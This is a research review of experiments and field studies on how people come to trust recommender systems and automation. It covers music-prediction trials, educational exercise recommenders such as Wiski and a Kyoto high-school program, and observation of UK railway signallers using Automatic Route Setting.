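Believing that a human chose the films made less difference in an experiment by Kunkel and colleagues, who divided 88 people into four groups. One group knew that the recommendations came from a program. The other three believed that a person in the next room was choosing films for them, and waited 46 seconds while a loading screen showed the supposed steps. The same algorithm chose the films for everyone. Ratings of the source's trustworthiness averaged 4.51 for the program and 4.47 for a person participants knew nothing else about, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. With about 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result fits the view that people have no general aversion to algorithms, at least for choices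 with little at stake.

### Trust over repeated recommendations

In *Dynamics of human trust in recommender systems*, Harman and colleagues (2014) tracked trust over a series of recommendations in two experiments with 400 people. Some recommendations matched the participant's profile and others did not. People trusted inaccurate recommendations more than they should have. When inaccurate recommendations were personalised, people lost trust in them faster and rated them lower.

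This fits the finding from AI advice that errors reduce trust more when people expect better. People expect more from a film labelled "chosen for you" than from one labelled "popular this week", so a bad film disappoints them more under the first label. Another possible reason is that personalisation makes errors easier to see. A listener who has never liked jazz knows at once that a jazz song is a bad match for her, but she can't tell whether it is popular.

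### The 2025 music experiment

It is hard to set a recommender's accuracy in such experiments because only the user knows the right answer. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* by finding out in advance what each participant liked. Thirty adults rated excerpts from 64 songs on a scale of 1 to 9. About three months later, the researchers took each person's 15 highest-rated and 15 lowest-rated songs and cut two ten-second clips from each. They excluded from the analysis two people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they took little pleasure in music.

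Each participant used three recommendation systems, for 60 song clips each, in an order that varied from person to person. Before each clip, on-screen text predicted whether they would like or dislike it. The predictions matched the person's earlier ratings 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, depending on the system, and nobody told participants which system was which. They rated each clip from 1 to 9 and, after every tenth clip, rated their trust in the system on the same scale. Meanwhile, scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker measured their pupils.

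People trusted the 80% system more than the 50% system, and the 50% system more than the 20% one. These differences were present at the first rating, after ten clips, and trust did not change significantly over the next 50 clips. Trust settled faster than in the glass factory, where it took 20 to 25 trials.

The design helped participants judge accuracy early. Cheung and colleagues fixed the share of correct predictions within every ten clips, so the first ten always included eight, five or two correct ones, depending on the accuracy level. A real service that is right 80% of the time would, by chance, get six or fewer of the first ten songs right for about 12% of users, who would start with the wrong impression. Finding no significant change among 28 people also doesn't prove that there was none.

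The system that was right 20% of the time was in one sense as useful as the one that was right 80% of the time. There were only two possible predictions, so a listener who reversed each of its predictions would also be right 80% of the time. People still trusted it least, which suggests that their ratings reflected how often it was right and not how much they could learn from it.

### How the predictions changed people's ratings

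The predictions also affected how much people said they liked the songs. A "dislike" prediction lowered ratings by an average of 0.78 points for songs that a person had earlier liked. A "like" prediction raised ratings by 0.55 points for songs they had disliked. Every clip came with one prediction or the other, so these figures must compare the two. They can't show how people would have rated a song with no prediction, or whether a "dislike" prediction lowers ratings more than a "like" prediction raises them.

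The evidence that people's trust in a system strengthened its influence is weaker than the evidence that its predictions affected ratings overall. In the main analysis, the system's accuracy made no significant difference to how far its predictions moved ratings. Cheung and colleagues then adjusted each rating for how the person had rated the same clip under the 50% system. After a "dislike" prediction, ratings were 0.26 points lower under the 80% system than under the 20% one, but there was no such difference after a "like" prediction. The effect is small, comes from a second analysis and appears for only one kind of prediction.

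### A model of what listeners come to expect

To describe how people learned what each prediction was worth, Cheung and colleagues used the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning from rewards. It keeps one expected rating for "like" predictions and another for "dislike" predictions, both starting at 5, the middle of the scale. After each clip, it updates the one that appeared:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (actual rating − old expectation)

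The gap in brackets is the prediction error, and a is the learning rate. Lee and Moray's model of trust works in much the same way, but here the moving quantity is expected enjoyment. The learning rate itself also changes, so that people learn faster after a surprise:

new a = b × (size of the prediction error / 8) + (1 − b) × old a

Dividing by 8, the largest possible error on a scale from 1 to 9, puts the surprise between 0 and 1. For each person, the researchers chose the starting value of a and the value of b that minimized the model's prediction errors.

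To take invented settings, suppose a starts at 0.2 and b is 0.3. The screen predicts that a listener will like the next song, and she rates it 8. The prediction error is 3, so her expectation after a "like" prediction rises from 5 to 5.6, and a rises to about 0.25. If she rates the next song with a "like" prediction only 3, her expectation drops to about 4.9. The disappointment more than cancels the earlier success because the error was nearly as large and she was now learning faster.

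| Accuracy of the system | Expected rating after "like" minus expected rating after "dislike" |
|---|---|
| 80% | +1.30 |
| 50% | +0.42 |
| 20% | −0.47 |

Under the 20% system, the model's expected enjoyment was higher after a "dislike" prediction than after a "like" prediction. Cheung and colleagues conclude that listeners had implicitly learned to expect the opposite of what the system predicted. The model alone can't establish this, because it learns from the ratings people gave after hearing the songs. People disliked most of the songs that the 20% system predicted they would like, so the model's expected enjoyment after a "like" prediction would have fallen even if listeners had noticed nothing.

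The pupil measurements are better evidence because the model did not use them. Pupils tend to widen at a surprise. After a "dislike" prediction from the 80% system, listeners' pupils were wider for songs they liked than for songs they disliked. After the same prediction from the 20% system, they were wider for disliked songs. One would expect this if listeners had learned which predictions to believe. However, both differences were only moderately significant, and a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite directions from the text.

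The brain recordings are further from being a measure of trust. Theta waves, a slow rhythm that researchers associate with cognitive control, were weaker over the front of the head with the 80% system than with the other two. Cheung and colleagues link this to uncertainty, which is greatest when predictions are right half the time. Their analysis pooled trials from all participants, so it doesn't show that a headset could measure how much a particular listener trusts a service.

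### When a recommender moves its own target

The model's results suggest that the predictions had changed people's ratings. The 50% system's predictions carried no information about a person's earlier taste, so the gap between the two expectations should have been about zero. The 80% and 20% systems were equally informative in opposite directions, so their gaps should have been equal and opposite. But all three gaps were about 0.4 points higher than these values. The simplest explanation is that "like" predictions raised the ratings the model learned from.

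A company that measures accuracy by its users' ratings has the same problem. Suppose a listener would, without any prompting, rate ten recommended songs 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 4.8, 4.6, 4, 3 and 2. If anything above 5 counts as a success, the recommender is right on five of the ten. If the words "you will like this" add half a point to each rating, the songs at 4.8 and 4.6 also pass, and measured accuracy rises from 50% to 70% even though the songs are the same. The recommender's next predictions will also build on the inflated ratings, so it may keep offering songs like the two that passed only because of those words.

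Outcome feedback protects people from misplaced trust less well with recommenders than it did in the earlier experiments. Inspectors in the glass factory could correct their trust in a warning light once they saw the glass, because the light had no effect on whether the glass was cracked. A listener who checks a prediction against her own enjoyment cannot test it as independently, because the prediction partly shapes that enjoyment. If trusting a system more makes its predictions influence her more, the system will seem to deserve her trust.

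The experiment doesn't show whether the predictions changed people's enjoyment or only their ratings. A recommendation may make a song more enjoyable, as friends' enthusiasm does, in which case the listener has gained something and the higher rating is accurate. But people may instead move their ratings towards the prediction without enjoying the song any more, which would be the anchoring that Hunsicker and colleagues suspected. Cheung and colleagues found no effect of the predictions on brain rhythms while the music played, but their measures averaged over ten seconds and could easily have missed one.

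A company can at least measure how much its predictions sway users' ratings. It could hide predictions from some users at random and compare their ratings with everyone else's, or collect ratings before showing any predictions, as Cheung and colleagues did. Earlier ratings are an imperfect standard because tastes change in three months. Recommenders for learning can also be checked against pupils' test scores, which are harder to sway than their opinions.

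### Wrong descriptions of one's own personality

Musical taste might be unusually easy to influence, because few people have firm views on a ten-second clip. People should be surer of their own character. In *Navigating AI Fallibility*, Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024) had students write a paragraph about themselves, supposedly so that an AI called SAMI could match them with teammates for a project, and complete a personality test. At least a week later, the students read what SAMI had supposedly inferred from the paragraph. The researchers had actually written these descriptions from the test answers. Some students got statements that agreed with their answers, and others got statements that said the opposite.

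In interviews, eight of the ten students with false descriptions found some truth in them, and the other two called them "not accurate at all". One student, who had rated her description very inaccurate, was relieved to learn that it was fabricated, because she had worried that it showed how other people saw her. Several excused SAMI, saying that their own paragraph had told it too little or that SAMI meant well. Students who could not see how it had reached a conclusion sometimes supposed that it had found a pattern humans could not see.

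The survey that followed had 198 participants, 141 of whom read false descriptions of themselves. All 198 rated their trust in SAMI after seeing two sample descriptions of other students, one accurate and one not, and again after reading their own. The change in trust was 1.14 points lower among students who read false descriptions than among those who read accurate ones. The change was also 0.92 points lower for ratings of SAMI's intelligence and 0.58 points lower for its likeability. These differences combine any fall among students with false descriptions and any rise among the others, so they overstate the harm done by errors if accurate descriptions raised trust.

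Students who knew more about AI reacted more strongly. The gap in trust between the two groups was about 0.6 points wider for every ten points students gained on a 25-point scale of AI literacy. Wang and colleagues warn that people who know little about AI may keep trusting a faulty system without complaining, which would give its developers the false impression that it works. People who know more may stop using the system.

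### Where the results agree with research on automation

The most consistent finding is that trust follows accuracy. Cheung's listeners ranked three systems correctly without any information about them, as inspectors had ranked quality monitors. Knowledge also seems to make people react more strongly to errors, as it did among the entomologists who judged insect photographs. Wang's students all knew enough to spot the errors, but they differed in whether they thought an AI could know better.

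Descriptions of how a recommender works also affected people's trust in it, even when its suggestions stayed the same. Stated accuracy and human-like features did the same for other kinds of AI. Descriptions may matter more for recommenders, because people often read them before trying any of the items.

The difference in stakes makes other comparisons harder. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and a listener who hears ten seconds of a song she dislikes is hardly vulnerable. Cheung's participants may have been reporting how often the predictions were right instead of how much they trusted the recommender, which would explain why their ratings settled so quickly. People choosing a mortgage or a university course from a recommender's list might be slower to trust it and to forgive an error.

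None of these experiments shows how much one bad recommendation lowers trust, or how many good ones it takes to restore it. Cheung and colleagues asked about trust only after every tenth clip and kept each system's accuracy constant, so their data can't be used to test for negativity bias or trust recovery.

The participants were mostly young, as is common in the field. Cheung's averaged 24.5 years and Kunkel's 25.6, and 64 of Pu and Chen's 72 were between 20 and 30. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) examined 124 papers that tested explanations in recommenders and found that the participants did not necessarily resemble the people who use such systems. Older listeners have had longer to form their tastes, so a line of on-screen text might influence them less.

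## Experiments with recommenders in education

Unlike a listener's opinion of a recommended song, a pupil's opinion of a recommended exercise can't show whether it was a good choice, because she may enjoy an exercise that teaches her nothing and learn a lot from one she hated. Researchers who study recommenders in education therefore have to measure learning, trust and acceptance (how often pupils take up what the program recommends) separately, but few have measured all three.

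### How a program matches exercises to a pupil

To choose an exercise, a program needs estimates of the pupil's ability and the exercise's difficulty. One method comes from chess, where players gain or lose Elo points after each game depending on the strength of their opponent. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, applied it to Wiski, a Belgian website with multiple-choice mathematics exercises. Every pupil and every exercise has a rating, from about 1000 for a novice to 2000 for an expert, and the program estimates:

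chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((exercise rating − pupil rating) / 400))

Wiski looks for exercises where this chance is closest to 70%, which means exercises rated about 147 points below the pupil. After she answers, the program updates her rating:

new rating = old rating + 160 × (result − chance)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exercise's rating moves by the same amount as the pupil's, in the opposite direction. Suppose a pupil rated 1500 gets an exercise rated 1353. A right answer raises her rating to 1548, and a wrong one lowers it to 1388. The loss is larger because, given the two ratings, she was more likely to answer correctly.

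Pupils on Wiski set their own starting rating with a slider, so a pupil who misjudges herself gets unsuitable exercises at first. If she starts at 1500 when 1200 would be right, she has only a 29% chance of solving her first exercise. Three wrong answers in a row lower her rating to 1164. The program corrects the error within a few exercises, but those exercises form her first impression of it.

Other programs estimate mastery concept by concept. *Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) describes one that researchers at Kyoto University built for high schools. The program finds the mathematical concepts in each quiz's text and estimates a student's mastery of a concept from how often she has solved quizzes that involve it. If it puts her mastery of inequalities at 0.28 and of parabolas at 0.18, it might give her a 20% chance of solving a quiz that needs both but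 depends more on parabolas. It then recalculates her mastery as if she had solved the quiz, and puts the quizzes that would raise it most at the top of her list. Dai and colleagues call this rise the expected learning gain, but it is only a rise in the program's estimate.

### Accuracy against explainability

A program like this is easy to explain, but its estimates are not very accurate. In *What's more important when developing math recommender systems*, Dai, Flanagan and Ogata (2026) compared it with matrix factorisation, which learns hidden numbers for each person and item, and with a hybrid of the two. They used 27,431 answers that 270 students at a Japanese high school gave to 1,919 quizzes. They hid a fifth of the results and had each model predict them. The table shows the results for the best version of each model.

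| Model | How often it gave a solved quiz a higher chance than an unsolved one | Typical error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept by concept | 64% | 0.51 |
| Hybrid | 69% | 0.46 |
| Matrix factorisation | 80% | 0.38 |

Random guessing would give 50% in the middle column. The concept model ranked quizzes better than chance, but its percentages were no more accurate than predicting a 50% chance for every quiz, which would give a typical error of at most 0.50.

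There is much less evidence on explainability. Twelve people with university degrees read explanations of the three models, based on invented answer histories, and stopped reading when they were satisfied. Dai and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy meant less explainability. But the model people found easiest to understand was not necessarily the one they thought most useful or most wanted to use. None of the twelve was a pupil, and most knew recommender systems well.

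### Why a pupil rarely learns whether a recommendation was good

A pupil finds out at once whether her answer was right, but this is little evidence of whether the exercise was well chosen. A right answer may mean that the exercise was too easy, and a program designed for a 70% success rate will have her fail three exercises in ten when it works as intended. Because the program gives her harder exercises as she improves, her success rate stays near 70% and doesn't reflect her progress. The benefit may show only in a test weeks later, and even then she can't know how she would have done with different exercises.

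Good early results could lead students to trust an AI more while it is harming their learning. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a Wharton study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than peers who never used it, but 17% worse in exams taken without it.

People also seem unable to adjust their reliance without being told the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Those who saw the right answers came to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time so far swayed participants as much as one that had always been right. Pupils are in much the same position with recommended exercises, since nobody tells them which one they should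 have done.

A hard exercise may seem like a bad recommendation to a pupil even if it is the best one for her. Dai, Takami and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation*, asked students to rate recommended quizzes and concluded that a good recommendation is difficult to define, because students' ratings may reflect how they feel about mathematics. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research on AI ethics, warns that an algorithm may also mistake a productive challenge for inability. Under Wiski's formula, a wrong answer always lowers a pupil's rating, however much she learned while working on the exercise. Her next exercise will be easier, and she may trust the program more because of this.

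### Real and empty explanations

Pupils who can't judge a recommendation by its results might be able to judge it by an explanation. Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested this in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (2022) with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18, using an earlier version of Wiski. That version found the seven exercises whose ratings were closest to 50 points above the pupil's, used the records of similar pupils to estimate how many attempts the pupil would need for each, and recommended the three with the lowest estimates.

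Each pupil solved five exercises and saw new recommendations after each one. Twelve pupils got a real explanation. They learned that the exercise matched their level and how many attempts they would probably need, and they saw a chart of other pupils' attempts. Another twelve got a placebo, a sentence stating only that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The remaining 13 got no explanation.

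The pupils then answered one direct question about trust and several others, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. The score covered pupils' beliefs about the site's competence, benevolence and integrity, whether they intended to return, and how transparent they found it. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen pupil who got the real explanation gave a higher rating than one from another group, where 50% means no difference.

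| Measure | Compared with no explanation | Compared with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-part trust score | 76% | 77% |
| Perceived transparency | 84% | 71% |
| Perceived competence | 72% | 74% |
| Direct question about trust | 63% | 33% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but those for the direct question were not. On that question, pupils with the placebo tended to give higher ratings than pupils with the real explanation.

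Ooge and colleagues conclude that a single question can't capture something as complex as trust. But perceived transparency makes up a third of their multi-part score, and pupils who have just read a reason will naturally agree that the site gives reasons. The pupils' transparency ratings barely correlated with their answers to the direct question about trust (0.16). The real explanation also raised perceived competence, which did correlate with those answers (0.68), so it may have affected trust, though it is hard to be sure with about a dozen pupils in each group and 16 comparisons.

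Pupils with either explanation accepted more recommendations than pupils with none. The placebo raised acceptance without raising trust on any measure, which is a reason not to treat acceptance as a sign of trust. Pupils without an explanation more often went back to the full list of exercises, where each was labelled easy, average or hard. Ooge and colleagues suggest that the labels served these pupils as a kind of explanation.

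Explanations may matter most for unfamiliar suggestions. In *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation*, Chau, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a course recommender at the University of California, Berkeley. Explanations based on the skills in each course description did not change students' overall ratings but raised their interest in the most unexpected courses. Students also reported more confidence in their decisions.

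### Clicking and learning in Kyoto's classroom trial

In February 2022, the Kyoto researchers tested explanations on homework that first-year students at a Japanese high school did over a short holiday. The students had to solve 20 set quizzes and 10 that they chose from the program's recommendations. Four classes saw only links to recommended quizzes. Three other classes also saw their estimated mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each quiz and how much solving it should raise their mastery. The 2022 paper reports what students clicked, and the 2024 paper adds test results from what appears to be the same trial.

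| Measure | Links only | Links and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations clicked (2022 paper) | 15% | 26% |
| Recommended quizzes answered (2024 paper) | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| All quizzes answered (2024 paper) | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Change in test standing, in standard deviations (2024 paper) | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Trust in the recommender, from 1 to 5 (2024 paper) | 2.80 | 3.05 |

Students who saw explanations clicked a larger share of the recommendations, although they rated the recommended quizzes no higher. They also gained 0.26 standard deviations on their classmates between a midterm test and the test after the holiday, enough to move an average student up about ten places in a ranking of 100.

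Greater acceptance can't explain this gain, because these students answered no more quizzes overall and slightly fewer of the recommended ones. Dai and colleagues think the explanations helped students see what they had not mastered. Among weaker students, those who viewed more recommendations improved more, with a correlation of 0.37. This was the only significant result among ten such correlations, so it may be due to chance.

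The evidence for the gain is also weak. The gain was barely significant (p = 0.048) on a test that looked only for an improvement, and would not be significant on one that allowed for a difference in either direction. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version, so one good teacher among seven could have produced the difference. They analysed only students who had opened the recommender and taken both tests, so the students analysed may have differed between the groups. These were 51% of students in the classes with links only and 65% in the others. The trust ratings came from only 69 students and did not differ significantly between the groups.

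The recommendations in this trial came from the concept-by-concept model, which was the least accurate in the later comparison, so getting students to accept more of them is not clearly a benefit. If the explanations helped, they may have done so by showing students their weak spots, which students could practise with or without the program's suggestions.

### Letting pupils steer

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. In a 2023 experiment, Ooge and colleagues tested a similar kind of control in Wiski with 76 pupils aged 12 to 17, and analysed the answers of 71. Each pupil solved three pairs of exercises. One group had no control over the difficulty. A second group could raise or lower their own rating by up to 10% after each pair. A third group had the same slider and also saw a line chart of how their rating had changed.

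The slider alone made no significant difference to trust. Pupils who had both the slider and the chart gave the following ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with pupils who had neither.

| Measure | Difference made by slider and chart |
|---|---|
| Direct question about trust | +0.78 |
| Multi-part trust score | +0.55 |
| Perceived benevolence | +0.61 |
| Perceived transparency | +1.04 |

Perceived competence and integrity did not change significantly. Ooge and colleagues suggest that pupils thought the site more benevolent because their charts mostly went up. The average rating in this group rose by 135 points, about 37 of which came from the pupils' own use of the slider. Under Wiski's formula, the other 98 points mean that a pupil got only about 0.6 more answers right over six exercises than the program predicted. Pupils had also chosen their own starting points, so a rising line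 could just mean that they had started too low. The chart gave pupils a sign of progress that they could not get from a steady success rate, but it showed the program's own estimate, which they had no independent way to check.

Pupils used the slider sensibly, usually raising their level after doing well and rarely after doing badly. When explaining their trust, pupils with the slider were also twice as likely as those without it to mention whether the exercises suited their level.

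The pupils' comments show that they interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. A few distrusted Wiski because it repeated questions they had already answered correctly. Another thought the repeats showed that "Wiski knows when I have some difficulties with exercises and when I don't". If pupils disagree about whether something is an error, an experimenter can't count errors as easily as in the plant simulations.

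Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, tested more kinds of control with 184 adults recruited online. Participants read course slides, marked concepts they had not understood and received recommended videos. Some could do only this, while others could also adjust the importance of each concept, choose the recommendation method, or sort and rate the videos.

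Average trust was between 4.72 and 4.97 out of 7 in all four groups, and the differences were far from significant (p = 0.965). Only people's sense of control differed. It was highest among those who could adjust the concepts and lowest among those who could sort and rate the videos.

When asked, between 55% and 74% of the participants in each group agreed that control had influenced their trust. The question was leading, so comparing the groups gives better evidence. However, everyone could mark concepts, so the experiment compared some control with more and doesn't show what happens without any. The same is partly true of the 2023 Wiski experiment, in which even pupils without the slider had set their own starting level.

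Neither experiment included deliberate errors. Control may matter more after a bad recommendation, because it lets a pupil ask for something easier instead of giving up on the program.

### Sensible-looking features and over-reliance

Explanations can also make a program's mistakes more convincing. In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (2025), Tang and Bosch had 179 American college students judge whether other students had passed a course, with help from a model's predictions. Each model based its predictions on five pieces of information, called features. In one group, experts had designed the features, such as how many of a student's scores were above the class average. In the other two groups, software had generated them. One of the generated features described a trend in mouse clicks that few people could interpret. All the models were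 right about 70% to 75% of the time.

Initial trust was 3.42 out of 5 with human-crafted features, compared with 3.11 and 2.70 for the two automatic methods. Tang and Bosch also counted how often students made the right decision, accepted a wrong prediction or rejected a correct one. These counts add up to 12 per student in each group. The percentages below assume that a quarter of the predictions were wrong, the share given in the paper.

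| Features | Right calls out of 12 | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-crafted | 8.7 | 90% | 80% |
| Automatic (Featuretools) | 7.9 | 80% | 78% |
| Automatic (TSFRESH) | 6.8 | 62% | 60% |

Human-crafted features made students more willing to accept both correct and wrong predictions, but only slightly better at telling them apart. A student who accepted every prediction would have been right 9 times. The features therefore helped mainly because the model was usually right, and the same willingness would have done harm with a less accurate model. Trust changed little over the session, so students' first impressions of the features seem to have lasted.

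These students judged other people's results and had nothing at stake except a possible $2 bonus. A pupil who reads a reason based on her own recent answers might spot a mistake more easily.

### A grade lower than expected

The closest experiment in education to one on a trust violation and an explanation is Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), which studied 103 people in an online course who had written an essay and graded their own work. Other learners then graded each essay, and an algorithm adjusted these grades for graders who were too harsh, too generous or unreliable. Each writer saw the final grade with one of three messages. The shortest stated only that the grade came from their peers. Another explained the adjustment. The longest also listed the original grades and the adjustment to each.

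Kizilcec counted expectations as violated if the grade learners gave themselves was more than two points above their final grade. Learners rated their trust straight away, on an index from 0 to 6.

| Message | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

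Learners who got a disappointing grade had lower trust unless they were shown the explanation without the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that explaining a fair procedure can help people accept a bad result. The original grades may have confused learners or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. The idea came from a university class in which students were content when their teacher promised to adjust unfair grades, but became upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades.

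Trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners who read the explanation, but 0.48 points lower among those who read it and whose grade matched their expectations, which closed the gap between the two groups. Kizilcec concludes that the messages made no difference to the second group, but with 103 people in six cells, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The trust index also includes a question about how well learners understood the grading, and an explanation should raise that score whatever its effect on trust.

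Kizilcec's experiment differs from trust repair in two ways. Learners received the explanation together with their disappointing grade, so it may have prevented a loss of trust instead of repairing one. The grade was also not necessarily wrong, since the learners may have overrated their own essays. A similar situation arises when a pupil thinks an exercise is too hard but the recommender has estimated her level correctly. Kizilcec's results suggest telling her how the recommender chooses exercises, but perhaps not listing all her recent wrong answers.

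### No classroom test of trust repair

No classroom experiment appears to have tested whether pupils regain trust in a recommender after it gives them bad exercises, or which messages would help. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* recommends that developers of educational AI design ways to repair trust after "ineffective learning paths or inaccurate assessments", but does not test any of these.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that more programming students reported a fall in trust after a long project with the coding assistant Copilot than after a short introduction to it. Students often attributed changes in their trust to whether its answers were correct. However, they could run Copilot's code to see whether it worked.

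Researchers could test trust repair on a site like Wiski. They could secretly raise some pupils' ratings by 300 points, so that the pupils solved about 29% of exercises instead of 70%, and then restore the correct ratings. Only some of these pupils would see a notice about the correction. The researchers could then compare how many recommendations the two groups accepted, how much they trusted the program and how they did on a later test. Teachers may reasonably object to wasting their pupils' time, in which case researchers could instead study the errors that programs already make at the start of each new topic.

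### The pupil and the operator

Without such a test, the best evidence on repair comes from people in quite different positions, such as the operators of simulated plants.

| | Operator of a simulated plant | Pupil with an exercise recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hours of training on the plant | Still learning the subject |
| Feedback | Output on the screen during the task | Marks at once, evidence of learning much later |
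| Stakes | Imaginary milk, sometimes a bonus | An evening's work, and perhaps an exam result |
| Choice | Manual or automatic control, but no leaving | Often free to ignore the program, sometimes obliged to use it |
| Other sources of trust | The researchers' instructions | A teacher and classmates |

Inexperience can lead people to trust AI too little or too much. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reports that people new to AI tend to reject it, that those with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and that very frequent users may rely on it too much. In the insect experiment by Nourani and colleagues, however, people who knew little about insects trusted a poor classifier too much. A pupil may be new to both AI and the subject she is studying. She might distrust the program because it is a computer, yet be unable to tell which of its recommendations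 are bad.

Ooge and colleagues observe that pupils who are drilling a topic lose little by accepting a poor exercise, but expect them to want better reasons for a recommendation when time is short before an exam. One pupil in the 2023 experiment worried that a teacher's test questions might not resemble Wiski's.

How much choice students have affects what researchers can learn from their behaviour. The Kyoto students had to do ten recommended quizzes, so doing them showed obedience as much as trust. They also had the quizzes on paper, so they could work without the program.

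Teachers can change how much pupils trust a recommender. Two pupils in the 2023 experiment trusted Wiski partly because they believed that teachers or experts had made it, and others preferred a teacher's advice because they saw Wiski as only a program. Teachers had set the starting difficulty of its exercises. A teacher's approval could keep a pupil using the program after a bad week, or a teacher's criticism could end her trust before she tried it.

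A teacher can also collect evidence that a single pupil can't. If a class practises parabolas on the program for a month and most pupils then fail the parabola question, the teacher has reason to doubt the program. To be sure the program was at fault, the teacher would need to compare the results with those of a similar class that practised another way.

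## Observation and surveys of systems in everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, people used an unfamiliar machine for an hour or two and lost little if it failed. Other researchers study people who already depend on a system for work or school. They can't control when the system makes errors and seldom know how accurate it is, but their subjects have real deadlines, long experience, and employers or teachers who set their own rules.

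### Signallers and Automatic Route Setting

Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has run on parts of the UK railway for decades. It sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect a bad decision, for example by setting a route before ARS does or by blocking ARS on one stretch of track. They rarely switch it off completely. The screen doesn't show which route ARS will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

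Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 signallers at four signalling centres, all men who had used ARS for at least five years. In each of 24 sessions, an observer sat near a signaller for 90 minutes and noted every five seconds what he was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea. Afterwards they rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale.

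Signallers behaved very differently even when they handled nearly the same trains. The time they spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% of the session. The researchers compared signallers at the same workstation and identified a group of eight who intervened relatively little and a group of five who intervened a lot. The table shows how many statements the two groups rated significantly differently.

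| Subject of the statements | Number of statements | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and competence | 6 | 1 |
| Understanding | 3 | 2 |
| Predictability | 3 | 1 |
| Faith | 2 | 1 |
| Feedback from the system | 1 | 1 |
| Overall trust | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness, dependability, personal preference | 3 | 0 |

Signallers who intervened less often had more trust in Automatic Route Setting (ARS) and felt they understood it better. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in real automation may differ fundamentally from trust in automation in the laboratory.

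The first conclusion goes further than the study allows. Laboratory researchers find that reliability matters by comparing machines that are right 70% and 90% of the time. The signallers all used the same program, so its reliability could hardly explain why one signaller trusted it more than another. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, so that belief couldn't distinguish the two groups. Understanding may well explain why two people use the same machine differently, but reliability is still the reason people trust some machines more than others.

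The test statistic was also only slightly higher for "I understand how ARS works" (2.85) than for "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to" (2.43), a negligible gap with 13 people. The researchers compared 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour. About three of these 57 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance, and nine were.

It is also unclear whether understanding came first. A signaller who understands ARS can tell when to step in, but one who steps in less also sees more of what the program does when left alone, and may understand it better for that reason, as in Lee and See's loop between trust and use. A single session is also an unreliable measure of how often a signaller usually intervenes. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

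The link between trust and intervention agrees with findings from simulated plants, where operators tended to use automation they trusted, but the results on monitoring differ. Muir and Moray's operators watched the pump less when they trusted it more, whereas signallers who monitored a lot gave ARS much the same ratings as those who monitored little. The sample may have been too small to show a difference, or signallers may watch their screens because it is their job; none left the workstation for more than three minutes.

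Signallers also thought ARS worked badly during disruption, and most considered themselves more competent than the program, yet they let it set most routes. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity, meaning that they trusted the system with some parts of its work more than others. An experiment in which participants could only switch the automation on or off would not show this.

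### Do students trust a chatbot as a person or as a tool?

Signallers need only judge whether ARS sets the right routes. Students converse with a chatbot, so they might also judge it as they would a classmate or a teacher. In *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) surveyed 229 undergraduates at one American university in autumn 2024 to find out which kind of judgement matters more.

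Their questionnaire covered two kinds of trust. Human-like trust combined ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues had described in coworkers. System-like trust combined functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Students also rated how much they enjoyed chatbots, how useful they found them, and whether they were willing to depend on them and intended to use them. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each kind of trust predicted each of these four outcomes, holding the other kind constant.

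| Outcome | Human-like trust | System-like trust |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Willingness to depend on the chatbot | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Intention to use it | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The 0.71 means that if two students have equal human-like trust, but one is a standard deviation higher in system-like trust, the model predicts that her intention to use the chatbot will be 0.71 standard deviations higher. Pitts and Motamedi had expected human-like trust to be the stronger predictor throughout, but it was stronger only for willingness to depend on the chatbot. They propose that trust in AI is a distinct form that neither older model fully describes.

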